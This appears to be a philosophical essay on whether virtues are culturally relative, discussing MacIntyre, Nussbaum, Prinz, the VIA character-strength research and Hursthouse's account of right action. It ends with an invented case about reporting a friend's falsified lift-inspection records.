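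This is good evidence that opposite rules can belong to the same virtue. But practices require less justice than MacIntyre needs. The chieftain who raids the next valley every autumn may well be engaged in a practice. Raiding takes skill and co-operation, the clan has stories of great raids to live up to, and the raiders need bravery, truthful scouts and a fair division of the cattle. But raiding does not require them to be fair to the people whose cattle they take. MacIntyre grants that practices can do harm, and he never meant the definition to be complete.

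In the second stage, MacIntyre considers a human life as a whole. A painter may have to choose between his work and his family, and he can't learn from either painting or family life how much of himself to give to each. MacIntyre describes a life as a story, specifically a quest in which people learn what a good life is by looking for one. The virtues then include any quality that keeps them searching. One of these is constancy, which a person can show only over time.

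In the third stage he adds tradition, because people begin such a search with inherited debts, loyalties and a long argument about what is worth doing. When a tradition is in good order, he writes, its members correct its past views and leave their present ones open to correction by better ones later. Aristotle, he says by contrast, thought people could discard his predecessors' work once they had his own.

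The three stages restore only part of a single list. Truthfulness, courage, and justice among people who work together have a strong claim to belong on every list, and constancy has a fairly good one. But a Benedictine monk who counts humility as a virtue and an Athenian gentleman who counts pride as one could both satisfy all three stages. Each could improve his list by arguing with others in his own tradition, but the account helps them much less in arguing with each other. MacIntyre may have come to want a firmer basis. In *After Virtue* he tried to do without what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* reports that he has identified himself as a follower of Aquinas since 1984, and that his *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) examines the social needs and debts of human beings.

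### Nussbaum's spheres of experience

Martha Nussbaum thinks that people can argue about virtue across traditions. In *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987), she worried that virtue ethics had become associated with relativism, here the view that virtues hold only for the culture that recognises them. If that view were right, virtue ethicists would have no basis for criticising a society that kept slaves or treated women as property. She points out that Aristotle, who believed firmly in the virtues, constantly criticised the customs of Greek cities.

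Nussbaum's solution starts from the areas of life, such as danger and anger, by which Aristotle sorts his virtues. She calls these areas *spheres* and argues that nearly everyone has to make choices in them. A "thin" definition of courage is a reliable disposition to act well in the face of serious danger, above all death. A "thick" definition also says what acting well there involves. On this view, cultures share the thin definition but disagree about the thick one.

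Nussbaum compares the names of virtues with the word "thunder". People heard a noise in the clouds and named it long before they could explain it. Someone who believes that Zeus makes the noise is talking about the same thing as a physicist, so one of them can be wrong about it. Linda Zagzebski's theory of exemplars uses the similar case of gold, but she starts from people we admire, while Nussbaum starts from situations that everyone faces. On Nussbaum's view, no society can lack courage as a topic, because its members will face death and will do it well or badly.

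One of her spheres is a person's attitude to his own worth, where Aristotle's list and the monk's seem furthest apart. Aristotle's name for the virtue, "greatness of soul", already favours the Greek answer, just as "humility" favours the Christian one, so Nussbaum suggests looking for a neutral name. Suppose we call it "proper self-regard". Aristotle's thick definition is claiming great things when one deserves them, and the monk's is recognising that one is weak, lowly and sinful. They can now argue about the same question: Aristotle could object that a man convinced of his own lowness will hold back from fine and difficult actions, and the monk could ask why the honour other men give him should measure his worth. Nussbaum says something like this argument really took place. The Stoics used "greatness of soul" for rising above external goods, and through them the phrase came to be associated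 with the Christian rejection of earthly things.

This improves on setting two lists side by side, because it explains how pride and humility can be rival answers to the same question. But the choice of spheres needs defending. The monk may say that his humility is about his standing before God, and none of the eleven spheres Nussbaum draws from Aristotle concerns the divine. Plato's *Protagoras* includes holiness among the virtues, and religion is at least as widespread as lavish hospitality, which does get a sphere. An atheist might accept a sphere for religion and say that the right way to act in it is not to practice any religion. Even so, choosing the spheres already decides a good deal about which virtues are on the list.

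### Shared problems and different answers

Nussbaum raises several objections to her own view. One is that a shared question may have more than one answer. People who want to define thunder have all experienced thunder itself, but people who want to define courage share only the experience of danger, and different responses to danger might be equally good.

She accepts that more than one account of a virtue may survive the debate, though probably not many. Ruling out the others would still be worthwhile. Aristotle mentions a law at Cyme under which a man was guilty of murder if his accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses, and we need not accept that as a local version of justice. She also thinks one general account can take several local forms. Customs about visiting differ between England and ancient Athens, but in both places friends enjoy each other's company and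 wish each other well. A judgement can also depend on circumstances without being relative, just as a good navigator's decision depends on the weather but is correct whether or not other sailors share his opinions.

These replies are convincing about friendship, where the differences are mostly matters of custom. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* (2021) tries out Nussbaum's method on that virtue, criticising Aristotle's account and offering an alternative based on contemporary understandings. Self-regard is a harder case. Nussbaum says that ruling out views of human worth based on original sin would be an enormous achievement. She is right, but that would require settling whether original sin exists, which an account of the sphere does not do.

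Nussbaum sees a greater threat in the objection that culture shapes the experiences themselves. The Epicureans thought people crave meat because others teach them that a simple vegetarian diet is not enough. Michel Foucault argued that the Greeks did not separate sexual desire from hunger and thirst, or think it mattered much whether a man's partner was male or female. They cared about self-mastery and who was active or passive. The Stoics even claimed that babies have to learn from the adults who rush to comfort them that pain is bad.

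She rejects the Stoic story as highly implausible and concedes that nobody has an "innocent eye", but replies that human experience overlaps enough across cultures to work with. All human beings know they will die, have bodies with the same needs, dislike pain, try to understand things, plan their lives, begin as helpless infants, want company, and make room for some kind of humour. People in Africa and Asia use protein in the same way as people in Europe, whatever their cultures teach about food. She thinks starting from bodies also lets us criticise the situation of people who have been so poor for so long that they have stopped wanting more. She adds that Sophocles' *Antigone* still moves modern readers, and that people from distant countries who sit down to discuss hunger usually manage to discuss the same problem.

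Nussbaum's spheres seem to support some items on a common list of virtues much better than others. Starvation hurts everywhere, so debates about sharing food have a stable subject. But if a Greek who worried about self-mastery and a Victorian who worried about purity had argued about chastity, they might not have been addressing the same question. Nussbaum herself says it is naive to treat modern debates about homosexuality as a continuation of Greek ones.

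The remaining objection Nussbaum considers, which comes from Karl Marx, is that some virtues may only be ways of coping with bad conditions, as the organiser's suspicion was. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would leave people with no opportunity for generosity, but a Marxist can answer that a society without poverty would not need it. Nussbaum admits that virtues concerned with property may not belong on a permanent list. She doubts that communism would also remove the need for justice and courage, as Marx hoped, because getting rid of one problem often creates another. She also thinks a being that could not die would live so differently from us that it would not share our virtues.

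She may have given up generosity too easily. In a commune where nobody owned anything, a man could still spend his free afternoon mending his neighbour's roof. Generosity could exist without private property if its sphere were making sacrifices to help others, rather than managing property. But then whether a virtue looks universal or local depends heavily on how broadly we describe its sphere, and a description broad enough to make it look universal leaves its content vague.

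### Courage among the Crow

Duclos argues in *Relativism and Action-Guidance in Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics* that virtue words are too vague to guide people until a culture fills them in. A mountain guide on Everest who says "always do the right thing" is no help to climbers. His main example comes from Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, a book about the Crow, an American Indian people. In the early nineteenth century, a Crow warrior who wanted to be brave knew what to do. He could plant a coup-stick, a marker that he would defend with his life, or steal an enemy's horse, or take a weapon from an enemy who was still alive. Later in the century, the American government destroyed the way of life in which these acts had a point, and a warrior could no longer tell what to do from the advice "do the courageous thing."

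Duclos concludes that Hursthouse cannot both base the virtues on something independent of culture and give useful advice. His argument seems to count even more against Nussbaum's thin definitions, which specify only, for example, that one should act well in the face of danger. But she expects the thick definition, not the thin one, to guide people. A culture could supply the details, and people could still use the thin definition to criticize them.

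The example of the Crow also gives her some support. Lear describes their chief, Plenty Coups, as looking for a kind of courage that would still make sense after the old wars had ended. If courage had just meant planting coup-sticks and stealing horses, he would have had nothing to look for. He seems instead to have already understood courage as a good response to danger and loss, and to have needed a new thick definition when the old one became useless. But he had very little to go on, and Duclos is right that a thin definition alone would not have helped him much. Robert Louden raises a related difficulty about modern plural societies, where neighbours may not share a way of life that fills in the details.

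### Prinz's challenge from happiness

Jesse Prinz thinks that the virtues lack a common foundation because ideals of happiness vary. He calls this the "Normativity Challenge", since it concerns why anybody *ought* to cultivate the virtues. As Birondo (2016) sets out the argument in *Virtue and Prejudice*, Prinz takes Aristotelians to say that we should have the virtues because they lead to well-being, the goal nature has given us. But psychologists have found that people in different cultures need different things to feel fulfilled. In cultures influenced by Confucianism, for example, well-being depends more on good relationships and social harmony, according to *Introduction: The Battle of the Books in Well-Being Studies*. If well-being varies like this, Prinz argues, nobody can derive a universal list of virtues from it.

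A virtue ethicist might answer that some conceptions of well-being are better than others. Prinz thinks this answer leads to one of two mistakes. If she judges by the standards of her own culture, she imposes them on everyone else. If she appeals to what human beings would want without any culture, she believes in "the myth of the noble savage", because having a culture is part of human nature. He adds that a conception of well-being from outside all cultures would be little use to people who have to live in one.

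Birondo replies that Prinz has misread Aristotle, and he cites Sebastian Purcell, who agrees. Flourishing in Aristotle's sense is a whole life of virtuous activity, so a man who had every virtue but slept through his life would not flourish. Studies of what makes people feel fulfilled do not measure this kind of flourishing.

This is correct about Aristotle, but it does not defeat Prinz, who could stop talking about feelings and say that cultures disagree about which activities make a life good. Answering "virtuous activities" would be circular, because the question was which traits are virtues. A better reply is that people can flourish in different ways with the same virtues. Jacobs (2023) denies that Aristotle believed in one specific way of living well, or thought that all virtuous people would have very similar characters. A fisherman who values harmony in his village and a lawyer who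 values her independence have different ideals, but the friends and colleagues of both need to be able to trust them.

Birondo's other reply concerns imposing one's values on other people. He develops an example of Prinz's in which farmers in a valley live by sharing resources, while herders in the hills work alone and are quick to use violence to protect their flocks. Birondo points out that the farmers can think their own way of life is better and still leave the herders alone. They may even grant that trusting strangers would be foolish in such dangerous hills. If the herders come down and threaten their lives, the farmers may have to threaten force in return, but this would be self-defence.

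The case is difficult when both groups have to share a society. Birondo argues that the farmers must then *take* reasons as well as give them, which means considering the herders' reasons with an open mind and sometimes accepting them. They might discover that they have been naive about danger. If they refused, and judged everything by what promoted their own well-being, they could justify almost any treatment of the herders. A virtue ethicist who revises her idea of flourishing in this way is not simply imposing it on others, and she does not need to appeal to a human nature without culture.

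Birondo has shown that believing in a better way of life does not inevitably lead to chauvinism, but not that the farmers and herders would end up with the same list. He says he is describing a rational possibility, not predicting agreement. They might each listen carefully and conclude that trust is a virtue in the valley and wariness a virtue in the hills. It seems reasonable to call these two thick definitions of a single virtue, such as trusting people as far as they deserve, but a herder deciding whether to let a stranger sleep by his fire will rely on the local definition.

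Prinz also considers whether one set of virtues promotes every form of well-being, and both he and Birondo find this implausible. They dismiss it too quickly, because although it is implausible for a long list, MacIntyre's argument suggests that a short one might work. Herders need courage in a storm, honesty from their brothers about where the wolves are, and a fair way to divide any pasture they share. The farmers need the same qualities, though in different amounts.

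### Partners in crime

Virtue ethicists can answer the charge of relativism more quickly by pointing out that their rivals have the same problem. Cultures also disagree about the rules deontologists rely on and the welfare consequentialists want to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "partners in crime" response and cites David Solomon's 1988 version. It adds that traits vary "markedly less" between cultures than rules of conduct do.

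The response succeeds against a critic who wants to replace virtue ethics with one of these rivals. It would be unfair to dismiss honesty because Lutherans and Bantu parents taught it differently, and then adopt a rule against lying that they would have disagreed about even more sharply. Prinz's evidence is also a problem for anyone who wants to maximise well-being, at least if she has to choose between the different conceptions of it that he describes. She can reduce the problem by giving people whatever they themselves count as a good life, but then she has to defend that theory of welfare to people who reject it.

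Pointing out that cultural differences are also a problem for the other two theories does not answer a critic who thinks that all three merely describe local customs, because sharing a problem does not solve it. It also does not help a mother decide whether to bring up her son to be proud or humble. She learns only that choosing rules for him would have been similarly difficult.

The claim that traits vary less than rules is more interesting, because it would give virtue ethics an advantage. MacIntyre's example of truthfulness supports it less than it seems to, because the comparison is between a general word and specific instructions, and general things nearly always vary less. People would probably agree on the rule "Do not deceive people without good reason" as widely as they agree that honesty is a virtue. They would agree less on "Never tell a stranger where your family lives", but also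 less on a virtue defined as readiness to tell strangers the truth. A fair comparison would have to match traits and rules that are equally specific, and cover many more cultures than the five Western sources MacIntyre began with.

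## What surveys, word studies and old texts show about agreement

Psychologists have tried to compare many more cultures than MacIntyre did. The best-known attempt is by Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman, two founders of positive psychology, which studies what goes right in people's lives. They wanted a counterpart to the manuals that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. *Introduction to a "Manual of the Sanities"* (Peterson and Seligman, 2004) describes how they arrived at 24 *character strengths*, grouped under the six virtues of wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence.

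### Twenty-four strengths and ten criteria

A group of scholars, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, began by brainstorming. Peterson and Seligman then collected dozens of older lists, from Charlemagne's and Franklin's to the Boy Scouts', and looked for virtues in greeting cards, bumper stickers, tarot cards and the profiles of Pokémon characters. This left them with far too many candidates. They looked for features that the candidates shared and turned these into ten criteria:

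1. The trait helps to make a good life, for the person who has it and for others.
2. People value it morally for itself, even when it brings no obvious benefit.
3. One person's showing it does not diminish the people nearby.
4. Its opposite has no equally attractive name. Flexibility fails, because its opposite could be steadfastness.
5. It shows in what someone thinks, feels or does, fairly steadily over time and across situations.
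6. It is distinct from the other strengths and not a blend of them.
7. Well-known models of it exist, in life or in stories.
8. Some children show it remarkably early (a criterion only for some strengths).
9. Some people lack it completely.
10. Societies have institutions and rituals for cultivating it.

About half of the 24 strengths meet all ten criteria, and the others meet most of them. Peterson and Seligman say that the criteria capture a family resemblance and are neither necessary nor sufficient, so a trait can fail one and still be on the list. Humility, for instance, is one of the 24 but seems to do badly on the fourth criterion, since its opposite could be proper pride. The criteria also came from the candidates, so finding that most candidates fit them is weak evidence that the candidates are virtues. Aristotle had a similar problem when he used his list to support the doctrine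 that every virtue is a mean.

The sixth criterion keeps the list short. Peterson and Seligman leave out patience because they think it combines self-regulation, persistence and open-mindedness, much as West thought good temper was made up of parts of other virtues. They report that whenever somebody proposed a missing strength, it struck them as a blend of strengths they already had. But they list curiosity and love of learning separately, although the same people tend to score high on both, because someone can be curious without studying anything systematically.

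They had as much trouble separating virtues from talents as Hume's opponents did. They conclude, "somewhat reluctantly", that strengths differ from talents at least in being moral traits, and that society has to decide which traits are moral. They add that people can squander a talent, whereas nobody complains that a man did nothing with his kindness. This is a good point about kindness, but creativity is also one of the 24 strengths, and people often complain that somebody did nothing with their creativity.

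Peterson and Seligman also excluded traits that not every culture values. Their examples are cleanliness, frugality and silence, all from Franklin's thirteen virtues. Because they selected traits this way, it is no discovery that every culture values the traits on their list.

To check the list, they and their colleagues later asked bilingual social scientists whether their home cultures had a comparable concept for each strength, and the answers from more than 30 nations supported all 24. Two other researchers held group discussions with Maasai in Africa and Inuit in Greenland, and both groups readily recognised every strength. These checks are evidence for the list because they could have failed. But it is easier to recognise a trait on a list than to think of it unprompted, and the checks do not show what the Maasai would have put on a list of their own.

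### The survey of old texts

The six virtues came from a separate survey, which Katherine Dahlsgaard published with Peterson and Seligman in 2005. McGrath (2014), in *Integrating psychological and cultural perspectives on virtue*, says they reviewed classic texts from eight traditions: Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Athenian philosophy, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. They chose traditions that have had a lasting influence on modern values and have important texts about virtue. The same six broad virtues kept appearing. Peterson and Seligman conclude that the six are universal, and suggest that evolution may have favoured them because they helped our species survive.

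This survey could not include peoples who passed on their morality by word of mouth, which excludes most societies that have ever existed, including the Crow warriors of the early nineteenth century. The eight traditions are also not independent. Christians and Muslims inherited much from Judaism and read the Greek philosophers, and Buddhism grew up in India alongside the traditions that became Hinduism. It may be fairer to count them as three or four sources.

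Even within one tradition, the list of virtues depends on which text someone reads. Mencius's four virtues do not include courage, but in the *Analects* Confucius says that the wise have no doubts, the humane no worries and the courageous no fears. Similarly, a list of Greek virtues taken only from the philosophers would leave out the speed in running that Homer admired.

The six headings are also broad, which makes agreement even easier. Transcendence includes appreciation of beauty, gratitude, hope, humour and spirituality, and it would be hard to find a tradition that praised none of these. Courage includes bravery, persistence, honesty and vitality. Peterson and Seligman are willing to call someone a person of good character if he has one or two strengths from each group. By that standard, an honest and energetic man could meet the requirement for courage even if he ran away from every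 danger.

Peterson and Seligman accept that cultures vary a great deal in the habits they value in particular situations. They say that the 24 strengths vary less, and the six virtues not at all. We would expect this pattern if agreement came partly from describing things more generally, since every culture presumably agrees with a claim as general as "good character is good".

Humility shows how the wording of a definition can produce agreement. Peterson and Seligman define it partly as not regarding oneself as more special than one is. Aristotle's proud man meets this condition, because he thinks himself worthy of great things and is right. He may fail another condition, which is not seeking the spotlight. The monk who thinks himself the least of men meets both. So Athenians and monks can agree on much of "humility" while disagreeing about how people should think of themselves.

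Still, the headings have some content. A people who admired only wealth and ferocity would not fit under humanity or justice, and none of the survey's eight traditions was like that. This is evidence against the view that lists of virtues can differ without limit. It supports something like Nussbaum's spheres, a shared set of topics with plenty of room for argument about each.

### Whether people's answers fall into six groups

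Peterson and Seligman's questionnaire has 240 statements, ten for each strength, and people rate how well each one describes them. If the six virtues are real groupings in people's characters, people who score high on one strength should tend to score high on the others in its group. Those who call themselves brave, for example, should also tend to call themselves persistent, honest and energetic. Researchers look for these groups in the scores using *factor analysis* and related statistical methods. They choose how many groups to look for, usually guided by a statistical rule, and the method shows how strongly each strength goes with each group.

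The psychologist Robert McGrath has done the largest analyses. In *Scale- and Item-Level Factor Analyses of the VIA Inventory of Strengths* (2011), he used the answers of 458,998 Americans and found five groups of strengths with every method he tried. He later used 1,070,549 sets of answers to see how the strengths divided as he increased the number of groups from one to five. With one group, all 24 strengths went together to some extent, modesty least of all. With two, he got "goodness" and "inquisitiveness", and with three, goodness split into "caring" and "self-control". McGrath prefers three groups because they appeared in all four of his samples and make intuitive sense.

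The table below sorts the 24 strengths by Peterson and Seligman's six virtues and by the group each strength fit best in McGrath's main American sample. Some strengths, such as hope and social intelligence, fit more than one group almost equally well.

| Virtue | Caring | Inquisitiveness | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | | Creativity, curiosity, love of learning, perspective | Open-mindedness |
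| Courage | | Bravery, vitality | Persistence, honesty |
| Humanity | Love, kindness | Social intelligence | |
| Justice | Teamwork, fairness, leadership | | |
| Temperance | Forgiveness | | Humility, prudence, self-regulation |
| Transcendence | Gratitude, hope, humour, spirituality | Appreciation of beauty | |

Justice is the only virtue whose traits all fall in one group, the caring group, which also includes love and kindness. Courage splits evenly between two groups, with bravery alongside curiosity and honesty alongside prudence. When McGrath set the number of groups to four, fairness and love fell into different ones, so the caring group seems to contain at least two kinds of concern for other people.

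The samples are very large but unusual. Nearly everyone in them had visited one of two websites about positive psychology and chosen to fill in a long questionnaire about their own good qualities. About two thirds were women, and almost nine in ten of the Americans had some college education. The non-American sample covered 190 countries, but nearly 60 per cent of it came from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. McGrath's smallest samples help a little. In one, 713 homeowners in Oregon filled in a paper version, and the same three groups of qualities appeared.

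McGrath also never tried six groups, because no earlier study had suggested that there were six. His results therefore show that smaller numbers work, but they don't rule out six. *Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of the VIA-72 Strengths Inventory* (2025) fills part of this gap by comparing models with three, five and six groups, using 470 adults' answers to a shorter questionnaire. All three models fitted the answers acceptably, and the three-group model did best, partly because it was simpler.

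Other researchers have found different numbers of groups. McGrath and Walker, in *Factor structure of character strengths in youth*, found four among 23,850 young people. Partsch, Bluemke and Lechner (2022), in *Revisiting the hierarchical structure of the 24 VIA character strengths*, argue that three may be enough for their German and British samples, but their three (positivity, dependability and mastery) do not match McGrath's very closely. Because earlier results conflicted, Diez, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *The network structure of the VIA-120 inventory of strengths*, used a different method, with more than 1.2 million respondents. *The Big Three of Character* calls McGrath's three groups the most frequently replicated result, which seems fair, but research has not ruled out six.

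McGrath and Brown (2020), in *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue*, treat the three groups as candidates for cardinal virtues: one moral, one concerned with self-regulation and one intellectual. But traits can go together in people and still be different virtues. Even if most fair people are also kind, a judge may have to be fair to a man she doesn't want to be kind to. Daniel Russell would add that virtues develop unevenly, so patterns in people's scores are a poor guide to the boundaries between virtues.

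For the same reason, the missing sixth group does little to weaken the survey of old texts. That survey records which good qualities influential thinkers praised, whereas the questionnaire measures which ones the same people tend to claim. Peterson and Seligman say they never measured the six virtues and would gladly move humour to another heading if the data suggested it.

Comparisons between countries have a similar limit. McGrath (2015) found support for the classification's relevance across cultures and for the existing translations of the questionnaire. *Character Strengths in 75 Nations* reports that people in most countries rank their own strengths in a similar order, with honesty, fairness and kindness near the top and modesty, prudence and self-regulation near the bottom. It also states that the samples for many countries are probably biased. Even perfect samples would show only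 how people describe themselves, not which traits they admire. Someone who has spent years trying to give up smoking may give himself a low score for self-control but admire it more than any other trait.

### Words and obituaries

All this research starts from a list that experts drew up. Another approach starts from ordinary language, on the assumption that people will probably have a word for any difference between them that matters to their community. In the 1930s the psychologist Gordon Allport and a colleague collected about 18,000 English words for describing people. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves or others on such words and looked for words that tended to apply to the same people. In English they usually found five broad dimensions of personality, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

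Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argued for a sixth dimension, which they called honesty-humility, after it emerged from studies of words in seven languages, including Korean and Hungarian. The researchers were looking for differences in personality, not for virtues, but their results suggest that speakers of quite different languages notice honesty and humility and tend to see them in the same people. Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, cite evidence that people who score high on this dimension divide resources more fairly.

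However, personality researchers often left out strongly evaluative words such as "wicked", which are among the most relevant to virtue. Word studies also miss traits that have no name, and Aristotle found four of those in Greek. Fowers and colleagues add that virtues differ from personality traits because people acquire virtues partly by choice, value them morally, and need practical wisdom to exercise them well. A trader who deals honestly only to keep his customers could still rate himself as honest on a list of adjectives, and his score would not show his reasons.

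Obituaries come closer to showing what people praise, because families write most of them and have only a few sentences to say what mattered about a life. Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, searched nearly thirty years of American obituaries for words associated with ten values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list they used, defines values as general goals that guide people's lives. Words for tradition, many of them religious, appeared in 80 per cent of the obituaries, and words for benevolence in 76 per cent. No other value reached 40 per cent. Men's obituaries contained slightly more words for achievement and power, and women's slightly more for benevolence.

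The main weakness is that a computer counted words without taking account of their context. In examples from Markowitz and colleagues, "wife" and "mother" count towards benevolence, so a notice that describes a woman only as a wife and mother would seem to praise her kindness. "Served", as in serving in the navy, counts towards conformity. "Surviving" counts towards security, but in an obituary it often just introduces the names of the children. The ten values are also not virtues, since someone can aim for achievement without having any particular excellence of character.

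Three other researchers avoided this problem by reading 930 obituaries from local newspapers in four American towns and recording how the writers described each person. Family, friendship and faith were central. The writers also often praised people for volunteering, for their sense of humour and for being sports fans, a quality that philosophers have hardly discussed. The descriptions differed more between men and women than between towns. The writers more often described women as "tough" or "survivors", which reminded the researchers of Tessman's burdened virtues. When the researchers read 74 obituaries from the *New York Times*, they found much more about leadership and intellectual achievement and hardly anything about family.

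This method gives a richer picture, but the results depend on how the reader sorts the descriptions. Being a sports fan might be a form of loyalty, or it might be something the dead man merely enjoyed. Families also customarily speak well of the dead, so they may leave out a quality they valued because the person clearly lacked it. All of these obituaries are American, so they can show how values differ within one country but not whether other countries share them.

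### From praise to virtue

If better studies showed that people everywhere praise honesty, they would refute a sceptic who claimed that honesty was merely a local taste. The most likely explanation for such agreement is that people everywhere need to rely on what others tell them, as MacIntyre argued about practices. The agreement would then be evidence of a reason to count honesty as a virtue, and that reason would justify including honesty on the list better than the agreement itself would.

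But people can also agree in praising something they should not. Meno said that a woman's virtue includes obeying her husband, and anyone who searched the same eight traditions for praise of obedient wives would find plenty. Yet obedience to husbands is not one of the 24 strengths. Peterson and Seligman could reply that much of this praise came from husbands, or that many people no longer think obedience admirable. Both are good replies, but they involve deciding whose praise to trust, which we cannot do by counting how many people praise a trait.

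Agreement is stronger evidence when people have judged independently, as the crowd did when guessing the weight of Galton's ox. If Greek, Indian and Chinese thinkers came to admire concern for others separately, their agreement is better evidence than that of a hundred Christian writers who had all read Paul. The evidence is also stronger if people who live with a trait's effects, such as servants and neighbours, praise it too. By these standards the case for kindness and fairness is quite good, although the surviving texts record few servants' opinions.

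Praise for a trait can also change when the trait itself has not. Markowitz and colleagues found that words for benevolence became less common in obituaries soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began and were still less common four years later. They cite other evidence that people became more benevolent during the pandemic, and suggest that isolation made caring behaviour harder for families to see and describe. The decline in praise does not show that kindness became less of a virtue. Similarly, a trait that few cultures have praised may still be a virtue. For much of history, few people admired tolerance of other religions, and a survey taken then might have left it out along with cleanliness and silence.

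How much weight praise deserves depends partly on the test a trait must pass to count as a virtue. For Hume, widespread praise is close to direct evidence of merit, once we have discounted prejudice and superstition. Zagzebski would ask whether the admiration survives reflection. For Hursthouse, praise is more like testimony from people with long experience of human life, who may be mistaken about what helps anyone flourish. Driver judges a trait by its effects, which people often don't know when they praise it.

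Psychologists disagree about how useful their lists of virtues are. Ratchford, Pawl and colleagues, in *What is Virtue?*, object that naming 24 strengths doesn't define virtue, just as cataloguing 20,000 species of bee doesn't define a bee. They think researchers who don't define virtue first will arbitrarily choose traits to study from a "bag of virtues". Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt (2024), in *Virtue Theory*, offer a general account of what virtues have in common, but deliberately leave aside the debate about which ones belong on the list.

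They do suggest that experiments could inform disputes about a particular virtue. Researchers could compare libertarian and liberal understandings of justice, for instance, to see which leads groups to co-operate better. A follower of Driver would have good reason to care about the result, but it would not change the mind of a libertarian who thinks people are entitled to keep what they earn, however badly the group then co-operates.

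## What an unsettled list does to advice about action

Libertarians and liberals can leave their disagreement about justice to future experiments, but a person who has to make a decision this week cannot wait for the results. To help her, virtue ethicists have to turn claims about good character into advice about action. If they are unsure which traits are virtues, they may also be unsure what to advise.

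### From the virtues to right action

Rosalind Hursthouse's way of connecting the two is the best known. Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, proposed that an action is right exactly when a virtuous agent in the same situation would do it. She later wrote "would characteristically do", because even a very good person sometimes acts out of character. With that change, her account has three steps:

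1. An action is right exactly when a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in that situation.
2. A virtuous agent is someone who has and exercises the virtues.
3. A virtue is a character trait that a human being needs in order to flourish.

Hursthouse calls the first step "purely formal". It connects right action with the virtuous agent, but nobody can use it without knowing what a virtuous agent is like. The second step refers us to the virtues, and the third gives a test for virtues, but people dispute its results. All the practical content therefore comes from the list of traits that pass the test. If two people accept the three steps and agree about the facts of a case, but one thinks a virtuous agent is honest and just while the other thinks she is also loyal, they may disagree about what she would do.

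Hursthouse allows that virtuous people may act differently in the same situation. One woman might take her father off life support while another keeps hers on it, and both may be right. But neither thinks the other acted wrongly, whereas people who disagree about the list of virtues often do think so. Hursthouse also holds that every flourishing life needs the same set of traits. Wives and mothers need courage as much as soldiers do, and judges cannot live well without kindness. So she cannot settle a disagreement between two groups by giving each its own list.

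### Rules made from virtue and vice words

Some critics thought that using the formula meant picking a moral hero and asking what he would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who prefers music while her parents prefer engineering. On the critics' reading, she would have to work out what Socrates would study.

In a 1958 passage that Duclos quotes, Elizabeth Anscombe recommended replacing "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "untruthful", "unchaste" and "unjust". Hursthouse's v-rules, such as "do what is honest", develop this suggestion. Someone making a decision can ask whether each option would be just, unjust or neither, then whether it would be kind, unkind or neither, and so on. The answer is very often "neither", so many disputes about the list make no difference to her choice. For example, a nurse deciding whether to admit that she gave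 a patient the wrong dose does not need to know whether wit is a virtue.

Hursthouse's main illustration is abortion, which philosophers usually discuss in terms of women's rights and the status of the fetus. She leaves aside what the law should be. She argues that even if women have a moral right to end a pregnancy, they can exercise it in cruel, selfish or light-minded ways. She thinks it is callous to regard an abortion as no more serious than a haircut. But she finds no vice in a woman who seeks an abortion because childbearing has worn her out, or because she hauls coal along tunnels for a living, as many women did in the nineteenth century.

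These verdicts take more account of circumstances than a general rule about killing would. They also depend on Hursthouse's view of how much parenthood matters in a human life. She expects some readers to disagree with her about that and about how to apply words such as "selfish". Someone who counted independence as a major virtue might see self-respect in a decision that seemed selfish to Hursthouse.

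### Louden's criticisms

Louden (1984), in *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics*, argued that virtue ethics guides action poorly. People expect an ethical theory to help them decide what to do, and he thought a theory about what kind of person to be could not help much. Good people sometimes do terrible things, so knowing that someone has a good character does not settle whether they acted rightly. Some acts do so much harm that a community has to forbid them outright, whoever commits them. It is also hard to tell who is virtuous, since a person's character can decline without anyone, including that person, noticing.

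Louden's other complaint is that virtue ethics is poorly suited to a modern plural society. Aristotle wrote for a small city whose citizens largely shared an idea of good character. A modern society contains many groups, each with its own set of virtues, so the advice to do what a virtuous person would do leads people to different actions. Even people who name the same virtue may disagree about what it requires. Duclos points out that an American today can appeal to courage to justify either joining the army or dodging the draft.

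Louden wanted to keep the virtues. *Robert Louden 'The Vices of Virtue Ethics'* (Waller, 2017) quotes him as saying that the ethics of virtue and the ethics of rules should be seen as "adding up, rather than cancelling each other out". V-rules partly answer his objections, because they apply to actions directly. We can see that falsifying a safety record is dishonest without knowing whether the person who did it is otherwise good. But v-rules do not answer his complaint about plural societies, since groups with different virtues will have different v-rules.

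### An example: a friend's false records

In an invented case, Nora and Tom service lifts in tower blocks. Nora discovers from some files that Tom has signed for brake tests on eleven lifts without doing them. Nothing has gone wrong so far. Tom is an old friend who took on her shifts for two months while her mother was dying, and he will lose his job if the company finds out.

Suppose first that the list consists of honesty, justice and courage. If Nora is honest, she will not countersign the records or lie to her manager about them. Honesty alone may not oblige her to volunteer what she knows, because honest people do not announce every truth. But justice does, since the tenants are entitled to lifts that somebody has tested. She will need courage because her workmates may never forgive her. If she had all three virtues, she would take the lifts out of service and report Tom the same morning.

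A second list adds loyalty. Philosophers worry less about loyalty to friends than about patriotism, though both can make people slow to believe bad news. A loyal woman who also had the other three virtues would still speak up, because somebody might die. But after stopping the lifts, she would go to Tom before she went to the manager. She would give him until the afternoon to report himself, and offer to go in with him. The first list gives her little reason to go to Tom first, since this gives him time to tidy up his papers and is a favour she would not do for an engineer she disliked. On the second list, she should probably do it.

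Different lists give more sharply different advice when less is at stake. Suppose Tom did all eleven tests a week late and backdated the forms. The brakes are fine, but the records are false, and other engineers gave up their weekends to finish on time. Honesty and justice are therefore still reasons to tell the manager, though less urgent ones. If nothing counts against telling him, those reasons are enough. But if loyalty is also on the list, a good person might well warn Tom never to do it again and not tell the manager.

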